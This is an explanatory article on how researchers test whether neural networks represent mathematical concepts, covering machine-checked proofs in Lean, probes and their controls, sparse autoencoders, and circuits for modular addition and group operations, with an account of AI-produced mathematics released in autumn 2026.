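# How neural networks represent mathematical concepts, and how to tell

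## What it means for a network to represent a mathematical concept

Artificial neural networks are programs whose behaviour comes from large tables of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Some now write mathematics at research level. Their text contains words such as "prime", "subgroup" and "norm", and mathematicians and computer scientists want to know what, if anything, inside the network corresponds to those words. A mathematical concept here is a notion that people can define and use in statements and proofs. To represent one, a network must at least carry information about it in the numbers it computes while it runs. This condition is weak, and much of the subject concerns what else to require.

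### Definitions, theorems and machine-checked proofs

A definition introduces a concept using concepts we already have. A whole number *a* divides a whole number *b* when *b* = *a* × *k* for some whole number *k*. For example, 3 divides 12 because 12 = 3 × 4, but 5 does not divide 12. A whole number greater than 1 is prime when the only positive whole numbers that divide it are 1 and itself. The definition of "prime" uses "divides", and the definition of "divides" uses multiplication.

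A theorem is a statement that has a proof, which is an argument deriving it from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. A standard example is Euclid's theorem that for every number *n* there is a prime larger than *n*. To prove it, let *N* be the product of all the numbers from 1 to *n*, plus 1, and let *p* be the smallest number greater than 1 that divides *N*. Then *p* is prime, since any smaller divisor of *p* (other than 1) would also divide *N*. If *p* were no larger than *n*, it would divide both the product and *N*, and so would divide their difference, which is impossible because that difference is 1. So *p* is a prime larger than *n*. For *n* = 5, *N* is 121, whose smallest divisor above 1 is 11.

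Mathematicians usually write such arguments in prose and leave small steps to the reader. A machine-checked proof states every step in a formal language that a computer can test. The most important such language here is Lean, which dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) introduces it with a proof that there are infinitely many primes. In Lean the theorem reads `∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p`, which means that there is a prime *p* at least as large as *n*. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

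The kernel does not test whether a definition captures what its author meant. If someone defined "prime" and forgot to exclude 1, Lean would still accept valid proofs about that definition. Euclid's theorem would still hold, but prime factorisation would no longer be unique, since 6 would equal both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and carry on. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on AI and mathematical discovery, gives the example that people could state the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, write `sorry` for its proof, and formalise results that depend on it.

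A formal library is a large body of machine-checked definitions, theorems and proofs that build on one another. Two examples are Mathlib, written in Lean, and set.mm, written in the older system Metamath. Every item has to name or unfold whatever it uses, so software can extract a dependency graph with an arrow from each item to the items that use it. The graph would have an arrow from "divides" to "prime", and another from "prime" to Euclid's theorem.

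### Tokens, layers, activations and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It might split "17 is prime" into "17", " is" and " prime". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the lists through a series of stages called layers. Each layer combines the list at one position with information from other positions to produce a new list. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for each token that might come next.

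An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Nobody assigns meanings to the individual numbers in advance. Training adjusts the network to improve its predictions, and any organisation in the activations is a by-product.

A feature is a pattern in activations that someone proposes as the carrier of a concept. Most often the pattern is a direction. If an activation consists of the numbers *a*₁, …, *a*_d, a direction is another list *v*₁, …, *v*_d, and the strength of the feature in that activation is the sum

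*v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *v*_d*a*_d.

If this direction represents "prime", the sum should at least be large when the text concerns a prime and small when it does not. Researchers look for such directions with probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, and with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

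### Presence, use and sameness

The claim that a network "has the concept of a prime" conflates three questions, and evidence about one often does little to answer the others.

Finding information about a concept in a network's activations is weak evidence that the network represents the concept. If someone can recover from an activation that the input was 17, they can also work out that the input was prime, because primality follows from the number. A better test is whether a simple readout, such as the weighted sum above, can recover primality without doing the arithmetic itself. Even then, the readout may be detecting something that only correlates with primality. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, the rule "ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9" agrees with "is prime" 81 times, while answering "not prime" every time would be right 75 times. A probe with 81 per cent accuracy on those numbers may therefore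 be detecting only the last digit.

A direction might track primality perfectly and still have no effect on the network's output. The network could answer "Is 91 prime?" from an association it memorised in training. To test whether the network uses the direction, researchers carry out a causal intervention, in which they change the activation, for instance by pushing it along the direction, and observe whether the output changes. If the answer flips from "no" to "yes", it depends on that direction, at least in that task. The flip does not show that the direction represents primality, since pushing on a last-digit feature might flip the same answer.

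Two networks, or a network and a person, can agree on every example tested and still have different concepts, so agreement is weaker evidence of a shared concept than it seems. For example, every prime *n* divides 2ⁿ − 2, and from 2 to 340 only primes do. The number 341 also has this property, but it is 11 × 31. If one network tracked primality and another tracked this property, no test on numbers from 2 to 340 would distinguish them.

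Even if a network identifies the primes perfectly among the whole numbers, that does not settle which concept of prime it represents. Among whole numbers greater than 1, two properties each pick out exactly the primes. The first is that the number has no divisors except 1 and itself. The second is that whenever the number divides a product, it divides one of the factors. These properties are no longer equivalent in the larger system of numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are integers. There, 2 cannot be factored further, but it lacks the second property: 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), so 2 divides the second product without dividing either factor. A network trained only on whole numbers could represent either concept or some mixture of the two, and so could a student who had studied only whole numbers.

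### Functional role as a test of sameness

If examples cannot settle whether two concepts are the same, we can instead compare their functional roles. A concept's functional role consists of the notions used to define it, the results that rely on it and the arguments it shortens. "Prime" is defined using multiplication and "divides", and unique factorisation relies on it. The substitute "*n* divides 2ⁿ − 2" agrees with "prime" on the first few hundred numbers but has a different role. Its definition needs powers of 2, and factorisation into numbers with this property is not unique, because 341 = 11 × 31 and all three numbers have the property.

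*Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) gives an example of a concept that shortens an argument. The numbers 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 8² + 1². School algebra proves that this holds in general. If *x* = *a*² + *b*² and *y* = *c*² + *d*², then *xy* = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)². This calculation leaves the reader wondering where it came from. Another proof introduces the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *i*² = −1, and defines the norm of *a* + *bi* as *a*² + *b*². Once one shows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms, the theorem follows in one line. Setting up these definitions may not be worth the work for this theorem alone, but it is worthwhile because the same ideas are useful in much of number theory. Proof compression measures how much a concept shortens a whole body of proofs, after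 subtracting what its definitions add.

In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G. (2026) proposes a more general definition, in which a concept is anything that reshapes a search landscape, the tree of possible moves a solver searches for a solution. An implicit concept leaves the moves as they are and changes which ones the solver tries first, as does the trained intuition of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. An explicit concept adds moves. For example, Euler asked whether a walker could cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once. Trying routes taught him almost nothing, but a single count of the bridges at each landmass, now called the degree of a vertex, settled the question.

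Asvin G. also objects to judging a concept only by how much it compresses. The Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes in a function of complex numbers, summarised what Gauss had found by counting primes in tables. It also made it natural to ask new questions, whose answers had consequences for the primes. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to examine what relies on a concept as well as how much text the concept saves.

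These accounts of functional role deal mainly with explicit definitions and lemmas, because people can inspect the roles these play. Avigad argues that a theory of understanding should describe abilities, and that it can do so whether students, symbolic algorithms or neural networks have them. On that view, a feature in a network could also have a functional role, but it would be harder to measure. A formal library records what each definition uses, whereas researchers would have to work this out by experiment for an activation. Research on AI-written proofs can also be limited to what is written down. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares the knowledge that AI-generated and human proofs draw on, using Euclid's *Elements* as the test case, and reports a distinctive AI style, but its evidence is the written proofs, not the activations behind them.

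### The releases of autumn 2026

These questions became more pressing in the autumn of 2026, when AI companies and their staff published more mathematics than people could absorb. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) describes one such release, made by OpenAI on 6 October. By the company's count, it contained 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems*, 2026). A family can include a main result together with its consequences or alternative proofs (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took as much computing as about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

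Not all of these results are secure. OpenAI warned that those without a Lean proof could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). At that point, about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal version. Outsiders have since checked some results separately. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several such efforts, including Alex Kontorovich's direct Lean proof of a result on the zeros of the zeta function and reviews that compare the formal statements with the manuscripts' prose claims.

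Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function and through them the distribution of primes. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative jointly declared both the statement and the proof correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the declaration, and Hadari and Koberda's account agrees with it.

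The certification rests partly on concepts that people had already defined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the formalisation of the theory of the zeta function for Mathlib, including a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So mathematicians know what the theorem says, but they know much less about the notions the proof uses to get from Mathlib to the conclusion. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

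Alpöge has offered a partial guide. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof needs a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. But he wrote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had supplied, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

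Hadari and Koberda distinguish knowledge, which a certified theorem adds to, from understanding, which requires a grasp of how the ideas are connected. For the Riemann proof, they distinguish checking a derivation of that size from extracting ideas that mathematicians can teach and use. Some of this extraction has begun on the October manuscripts. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searches 38 of the 372 families for new lemmas, constructions and proof mechanisms, and tries to distinguish them from established tools and new combinations of those tools. Xie does not certify the proofs and leaves the novelty of the finds for further study. The inventory is drawn entirely from the text of the manuscripts. Outside researchers cannot determine whether the network relied on anything similar in its activations, because they cannot record those activations while OpenAI keeps the model unreleased.

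## Finding concepts in activations with probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to run a network and record its activations to look for concepts in them, so they use small networks they train themselves or language models with public weights. To use a probe, a researcher chooses a concept and tests whether the activations carry information about it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a long list of features from the activations, and the researcher then works out what each one responds to. Neither method measures a concept's functional role.

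### Early evidence from distances

Some early studies measured which vectors lay close together. In *IsarStep*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to fill in missing steps in proofs written for the proof assistant Isabelle, using 820,000 examples. They examined the embeddings, the lists of 512 numbers that a network assigns to each token before any layer processes it. The nearest neighbours of "Borel measurable" included "almost everywhere", "integrable" and "null set", which also belong to measure theory. When they added the vectors for "bounded" and "closed", the closest tokens to the sum were those two words and "compact". In Euclidean space the compact sets are exactly the closed and bounded ones, so the result is suggestive. But symbols that appear in the same proofs may end up close together even if the network has learned nothing like a definition.

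In *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) looked for intermediate values that don't appear in the input, such as the 8 in (3 + 5)/2. They studied two transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on a dataset of 112 million mathematics problems. If the activation at the plus sign encodes the sum, problems with similar sums should have similar activations there. Across pairs of problems, the distance between activations at an operator correlated with the difference in that operator's values at 0.310 for one network and 0.314 for the other, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. When the values came from other operators in the same problems, the correlations fell to 0.122 and 0.167. So the networks encode intermediate values mainly at the positions of their operators, though the correlation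 is weak. Other symbols in the same subexpression also carried some of the information.

### A linear probe, step by step

Suppose we want to know whether a language model's activations carry information about primality. We take the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and label the primes 1 and the rest 0. We then put each number into the same sentence, such as "Consider the number 17", run the unchanged model on it, and record the activation at the last token in one layer.

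We set aside 200 of the labelled activations and fit the probe to the other 800. For an activation *a*₁, …, *a*_d, a linear probe computes

*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*_d*a*_d + *b*

and turns the result into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*), that the number is prime. Fitting means adjusting the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities agree with the labels as closely as possible. The fitted weights form a direction, so the probe supplies a candidate feature as well as a score. For a concept with several categories, the probe computes one such sum for each category.

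Finally, we count how many of the 200 held-out numbers the probe classifies correctly. Its accuracy on the 800 numbers it was trained on is almost useless as evidence, because a probe with several thousand weights can usually fit 800 labels of any kind, including random ones. We also have to compare the held-out accuracy with that of always answering "not prime", which is right for about 83 per cent of these numbers.

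### Random labels, untrained networks and raw inputs

A probe can also score well by memorising individual items. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe on these labels, which it could learn only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

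A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the second is much weaker evidence about ELMo because it did nearly as well on the random ones. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better, as ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

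This control is informative only if the held-out examples include items from the probe's training set. In the primality example each number occurs once, so memorising random labels in training would not help the probe predict those of held-out numbers. The control would need several sentences for each number. Researchers also adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict success from a model's state partway through its reasoning, and a probe could score well by detecting only how far the reasoning has progressed. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position leaves position as the only useful clue. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest scored higher than this control.

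A probe's accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe, so it does not completely isolate the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy drops substantially when the activations come from an untrained network.

One check on a probe is to repeat the experiment on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input, and a probe may be able to work from that. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, probes reached 94 per cent accuracy on a trained language model and 84 per cent on an untrained one, so only the ten-point difference is evidence of anything the model learned.

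The third control is to train the same probe on the raw input. If the probe does as well there as on the activations, the network's processing may have added nothing. For primality, the raw input would be the number's digits, and a probe that had found only the last-digit rule would do equally well on both.

### Commutativity, the identity and subgroups

Groups are a good test for these methods because a network can learn to calculate in a group without being taught group theory. A group is a set with an operation, written ⋆, that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation is associative, an identity element *e* leaves every element unchanged, and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give *e*. For example, the whole numbers from 0 to 99 form a group called *C*₁₀₀ if we add them and keep the remainder after dividing by 100. Its identity is 0. The even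 numbers in it form a subgroup, because adding two of them always gives an even number.

Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, trained networks to predict *g* ⋆ *h* from *g* and *h*, then looked for concepts that had no labels in the training data. They used seven cyclic groups with 64 to 512 elements, including *C*₁₀₀; the symmetric groups *S*₄, *S*₅ and *S*₆, which consist of all rearrangements of four, five or six objects; and five dihedral groups from *D*₃₀ to *D*₂₄₀, where *D*ₙ consists of the rotations and reflections of a regular *n*-sided polygon. Some networks were transformers, and the others were multilayer perceptrons, a simpler type that passes its whole input through a stack of layers. For *C*₁₀₀, the transformers trained on 80 per cent of the 10,000 possible pairs.

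The researchers looked for each concept in up to three ways. They checked whether performance on the cases the concept covers changed separately from overall performance during training, tested whether the network applied the concept to elements that were not in its training data, and examined the activations.

Kvinge and colleagues tested whether networks learned commutativity, the rule that *g* ⋆ *h* = *h* ⋆ *g*, in the cyclic groups. They first measured how often the network gave the same answer to a pair and its reverse. A lookup table with no errors would always do so, so they compared this with how often the network gave the same answer to other pairs with equal results, such as 30 + 40 and 20 + 50. During training, agreement fell less and recovered sooner for reversed pairs than for the other pairs. They then withheld every pair containing a particular element. For those pairs, agreement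 fell early in training and never recovered, but it stayed above the 1 in 100 that independent guessing would give in *C*₁₀₀. The activations for reversed pairs were also more alike than those for other pairs with equal results. Kvinge and colleagues call each test weak on its own, and conclude that the networks learned some notion of commutativity, though not a robust one. They also point out that commutativity is easier for transformers to learn, because a transformer represents *g* by the same vector in either position, apart from a marker for the position.

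The researchers found no sign that the networks had learned the identity, *e*. Accuracy on pairs containing *e* rose along with overall accuracy, and no network reliably answered *g* to *g* ⋆ *e* if *g* had been missing from its training data. This last test may have been too hard. The networks received each element as an arbitrary symbol, so a network not trained on *g* could not learn that the input and output symbols for *g* stand for the same element. The researchers could not think of a pattern in the activations that would correspond to the identity, so they had nothing to probe for, and they leave open whether the networks lacked the concept or the tests missed it. There was probably also little pressure to learn the identity, because in *C*₁₀₀ it is involved in only 199 of the 10,000 pairs, while commutativity applies to all of them.

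Accuracy during training again showed no evidence of subgroups, but the activations did. The researchers trained linear probes to tell whether *g* and *h* both belonged to a given subgroup. They tried the subgroups of 50 and 20 elements in *C*₁₀₀, the rotations in *D*₃₀ and *D*₅₀, and the 60 even permutations in *S*₅ (those produced by an even number of swaps). As a control, they trained probes on random subsets of the same size. The probes generally did substantially better on the subgroups, especially in later layers.

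A multilayer perceptron's input lists *g* and *h* explicitly, so a linear probe can pick out any subset from the input alone. Its success in an early layer therefore means little, and later layers matter more. In the transformers, the probe read the activation at the equals sign. That activation is the same for every pair before the first layer, so anything the probe finds in a later layer comes from the network's own processing.

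Part of the gap between the subgroup and the random subsets could come from the answer rather than from any representation of the subgroup. The product of two even permutations is always even, so an activation that encodes the answer already carries some information about whether both inputs were even. For a random subset, the answer carries almost no information about whether both inputs were in the subset. A probe trained with only the correct answer as input would show how much of the gap the answer explains.

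The results also varied from run to run. Apparently, two networks can solve the same task equally well but differ in whether a subgroup is easy to read from their activations. Some networks calculated accurately in the group even though probes for the subgroup did little better than guessing. In *S*₅, a subgroup was detectable in transformers that took more than 100 passes through the data to converge, but not in those that took 20 to 50.

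### Information a network does not use

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a language model's final layer was tested on trials where the model had chosen the wrong value from about 50 candidates. The probe recovered the right value 73.9 per cent of the time, against about 2 per cent by chance.

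A probe may rely on some features that have no effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a test of a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Switching off small sets of model features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27 per cent of the model's outputs. Switching off sets of the same size that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and switching off random sets changed 1 per cent.

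*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares probe accuracy with causal effect in networks that count objects in images. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the activations corresponding to the objects, but changing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing them did affect the answer, although a probe could read the count only weakly. A researcher who chose a layer by probe accuracy alone would have picked one where changing these activations had no effect on the answer.

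### Information a probe misses

A linear probe can fail even when an activation contains the information, because a weighted sum may not be able to extract it. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 when *x* is odd and 0 when it is even, and a second number does the same for *y*. These two numbers determine whether *x* + *y* is odd, since the sum is odd exactly when one of them is 1 and the other is 0. But no weighted sum of the two numbers with a single threshold gives the right answer for all four combinations.

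Earlier studies had used linear probes to recover a number's value from a language model and got low accuracy, which suggested that the models represented numbers imprecisely. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tested the embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999 in models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Their best probe was designed for numbers encoded as waves of different frequencies, like the hands of several clocks turning at different speeds. It recovered the exact value almost perfectly in most models. Its accuracy was zero on both controls, which were random vectors and embeddings shuffled between numbers.

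The wave-based probe did poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B, even though that model got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong. It presumably encodes numbers in some other way. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends the method to every layer of six models reading ordinary text, and treats the probe's accuracy as a lower bound on how accurate the representations are.

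A more flexible probe will miss less, but it may compute the concept itself rather than read it from the activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore separates whether information is present from whether a linear probe can read it and how complex a probe has to be. When a probe fails, we can conclude only that probes of that kind, at that layer and with that much data, did not find the concept.

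### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, because it learns its dictionary simply by rebuilding activations. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. In the form used by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation **x** into a list of feature strengths,

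**f** = σ(*W*_enc **x** + **b**_enc),

where σ sets negative values to zero or does something similar. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

**x̂** = *W*_dec **f** + **b**_dec.

Each column of *W*_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and **f** gives the amount of each to add. The dictionary contains many more directions than **x** has numbers. In its basic version, training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

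‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*_m|).

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises strong or numerous features, and λ sets how heavily.

For example, an SAE whose dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly in two ways. It can use the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, or only the third with strength 5. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the loss is lower with the single feature. If many activations point in that direction, training will tend to make it one of the dictionary's directions. Some SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit and keep only the *K* strongest features for each activation.

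He and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on a small model in the Qwen3 family, aiming for 80 or 160 active features per token. They measured how much of the variation in the activations the reconstructions captured, and how much worse the model predicted text when it ran on the reconstructions instead. Allowing more active features had little effect on the variation captured but generally improved the predictions. A reconstruction can therefore be numerically close to the original activations and still lose information the model uses to predict text.

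SAE features come without names, so researchers collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and look for what they share, often by asking a language model to write a description. Many of these descriptions refer to particular words, which raises separate problems. SAEs can also find describable features in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and in many settings obtained description scores similar to those for trained models. Studies that use SAEs therefore need an untrained network as a control, as studies that use probes do.

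*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a different control, in which part of the SAE stays at or near its random starting values. Fully trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons, but they were significantly better at identifying known concepts from a single feature in only 21, and at changing the model's behaviour in only 20. This shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee useful features, although some real differences may have gone undetected because each comparison used three training runs.

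When the concept is known in advance, a probe is usually the better choice. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did not outperform those trained directly on the activations. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that researchers could not have specified. This use would be more valuable for mathematics, since nobody can write labels for a notion that no mathematician has yet defined.

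### Detecting, separating and approximating a concept

When an SAE feature seems to match a concept, we need a standard for how good the match is. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) treats a concept as a set of activations and compares it with the set on which a feature, or a group of features, is active. The paper distinguishes three levels of match.

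Suppose the observed inputs are the numbers from 2 to 10, so that the primes are {2, 3, 5, 7}. A feature that is active on {2, 3, 5, 7, 9} *detects* the concept because it covers every prime, though it also covers 9. A feature that is active on exactly {2, 3, 5, 7} *separates* the primes from the other observed inputs. To *approximate* the concept, a feature must also match it on inputs outside the observed data. The property "*n* divides 2ⁿ − 2" separates the primes from the other numbers from 2 to 340 but does not approximate them, because it includes the composite number 341.

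Zhang and colleagues also prove when each kind of match is possible. In a basic SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. One feature can therefore separate a concept only if a flat boundary can divide it from everything else, which is impossible when other concepts surround it. Several features together can separate a surrounded concept, as long as no other data lie between its points. Close approximation is harder because the concept must be convex (any point between two of its members also belongs to it), with at most negligible exceptions.

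Their experiments used artificial clusters of points in two dimensions, not mathematical concepts. They scored matches with F1, which is 1 when the features cover the whole concept and nothing else. For a concept that no single feature could separate, the score rose from 0.41 with one feature to 0.85 with four. One feature separated another concept perfectly, but the best approximation of that concept used several features and scored only 0.93, because approximation also penalises activity in regions without data. They then asked which concept best matched the features they had chosen for a given concept. Averaged over their settings, it was a different concept in 69 per cent of cases for the smallest SAEs in the comparison and 10 per cent for the largest. The feature that best matches "prime" may therefore be a better match for some other concept.

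Approximation is the strictest of these standards, but it compares only sets, so it does not distinguish between two definitions of "prime" that agree on every whole number.

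## Networks trained on group operations, and proofs about them

For some small networks, researchers have tried to work out the whole calculation, from the input to the answer. This can show what a network does with a feature, which we can't learn just from knowing which inputs activate it. Most of these networks learn a group operation, as those of Kvinge and colleagues did, and networks of this kind are where we best understand what internal concepts do. The results concern activations and weights, and they show what a concept does in one network's calculation, which is narrower than its functional role in mathematics.

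### Adding with waves

To add modulo *p*, we keep only the remainder after dividing by *p*, as in the group *C*₁₀₀. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this for *p* = 113. The network receives *a* and *b* as arbitrary symbols, computes a score for each possible answer *c*, and gives the answer with the highest score. The scores turned out to be close to a sum of waves,

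score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*),

where the sum runs over a few whole numbers *k*, called frequencies. In the trained network each wave also has its own weight.

With *p* = 5, *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and the single frequency *k* = 1, the scores for *c* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81. The network outputs 2, which is correct because 3 + 4 = 7 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, and here that happens only at *c* = 2.

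The network computes these scores in three steps. It first places *a* and *b* on a circle, by turning *a* into cos(2π*ka*/*p*) and sin(2π*ka*/*p*) and doing the same for *b*. In the example the numbers are 72 degrees apart, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. The middle of the network then adds the two angles, using the identities cos(*u* + *v*) = cos *u* cos *v* − sin *u* sin *v* and sin(*u* + *v*) = sin *u* cos *v* + cos *u* sin *v*. The total is 504 degrees, or one full turn plus 144, the position of 2. Finally, the network compares this position with that of every *c*. A weighted sum is enough for this, because cos(*u* − *v*) = cos *u* cos *v* + sin *u* sin *v* and the network can store the cosine and sine for each *c* in its weights.

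One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but it leaves little room for error when *p* is large. With *p* = 113 and *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight these equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores −1.97.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. The network's final step reads almost entirely from ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted wave in *a* + *b* explains more than 90 per cent of the variation. Replacing the network's scores with the five fitted waves improved its predictions. The network also depends on these waves, since removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing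 the others improved it slightly.

The network trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs and soon memorised them, but it began to answer the remaining pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the waves separately and found that the waves had been growing steadily before accuracy on new pairs jumped. A concept can therefore form in a network well before the network's answers show it, so tests that track only accuracy can miss it.

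Some networks add differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that one-layer transformers use three to eight frequencies, that multilayer perceptrons use many more, and that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar waves in a quite different type of network, an image generator that learned to add numbers given as pictures.

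Multiplication modulo *p* seemed to be an exception, because networks trained on it appeared to need every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the variable that earlier analyses used. Modulo 5, every number except 0 is a power of 2: 1 = 2⁰, 2 = 2¹, 4 = 2² and 3 = 2³. To multiply 3 by 4, we can add their exponents, 3 and 2, and keep the remainder modulo 4, which is 1, so the answer is 2¹ = 2. When the researchers looked for waves in the exponents instead of the numbers, a few frequencies were enough.

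### Representations or cosets

Mathematicians can describe the elements of a group by matrices even when, as in most groups, the elements are not positions on a circle. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that ρ(*g*)ρ(*h*) = ρ(*g* ⋆ *h*). It is irreducible if it does not split into smaller representations. For addition modulo 113, each frequency corresponds to an irreducible representation whose matrices rotate the plane.

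*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks use such matrices for any finite group. In this account, the network looks up ρ(*g*) and ρ(*h*), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer *z* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*g* ⋆ *h* ⋆ *z*⁻¹). The trace is largest when this matrix is the identity, as it always is for the right answer. A rotation through an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ, so for modular addition the scores are twice the wave scores.

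The account predicts that a network's scores are sums of traces, and that the product matrix can be recovered from the activations. Chughtai and colleagues tested both predictions on a network trained on *S*₅, which contains 120 permutations. The sign representation, which is 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones, and the four-dimensional standard representation together explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. The researchers recovered the product matrices for both almost exactly. When they removed the standard representation's product matrix from the activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

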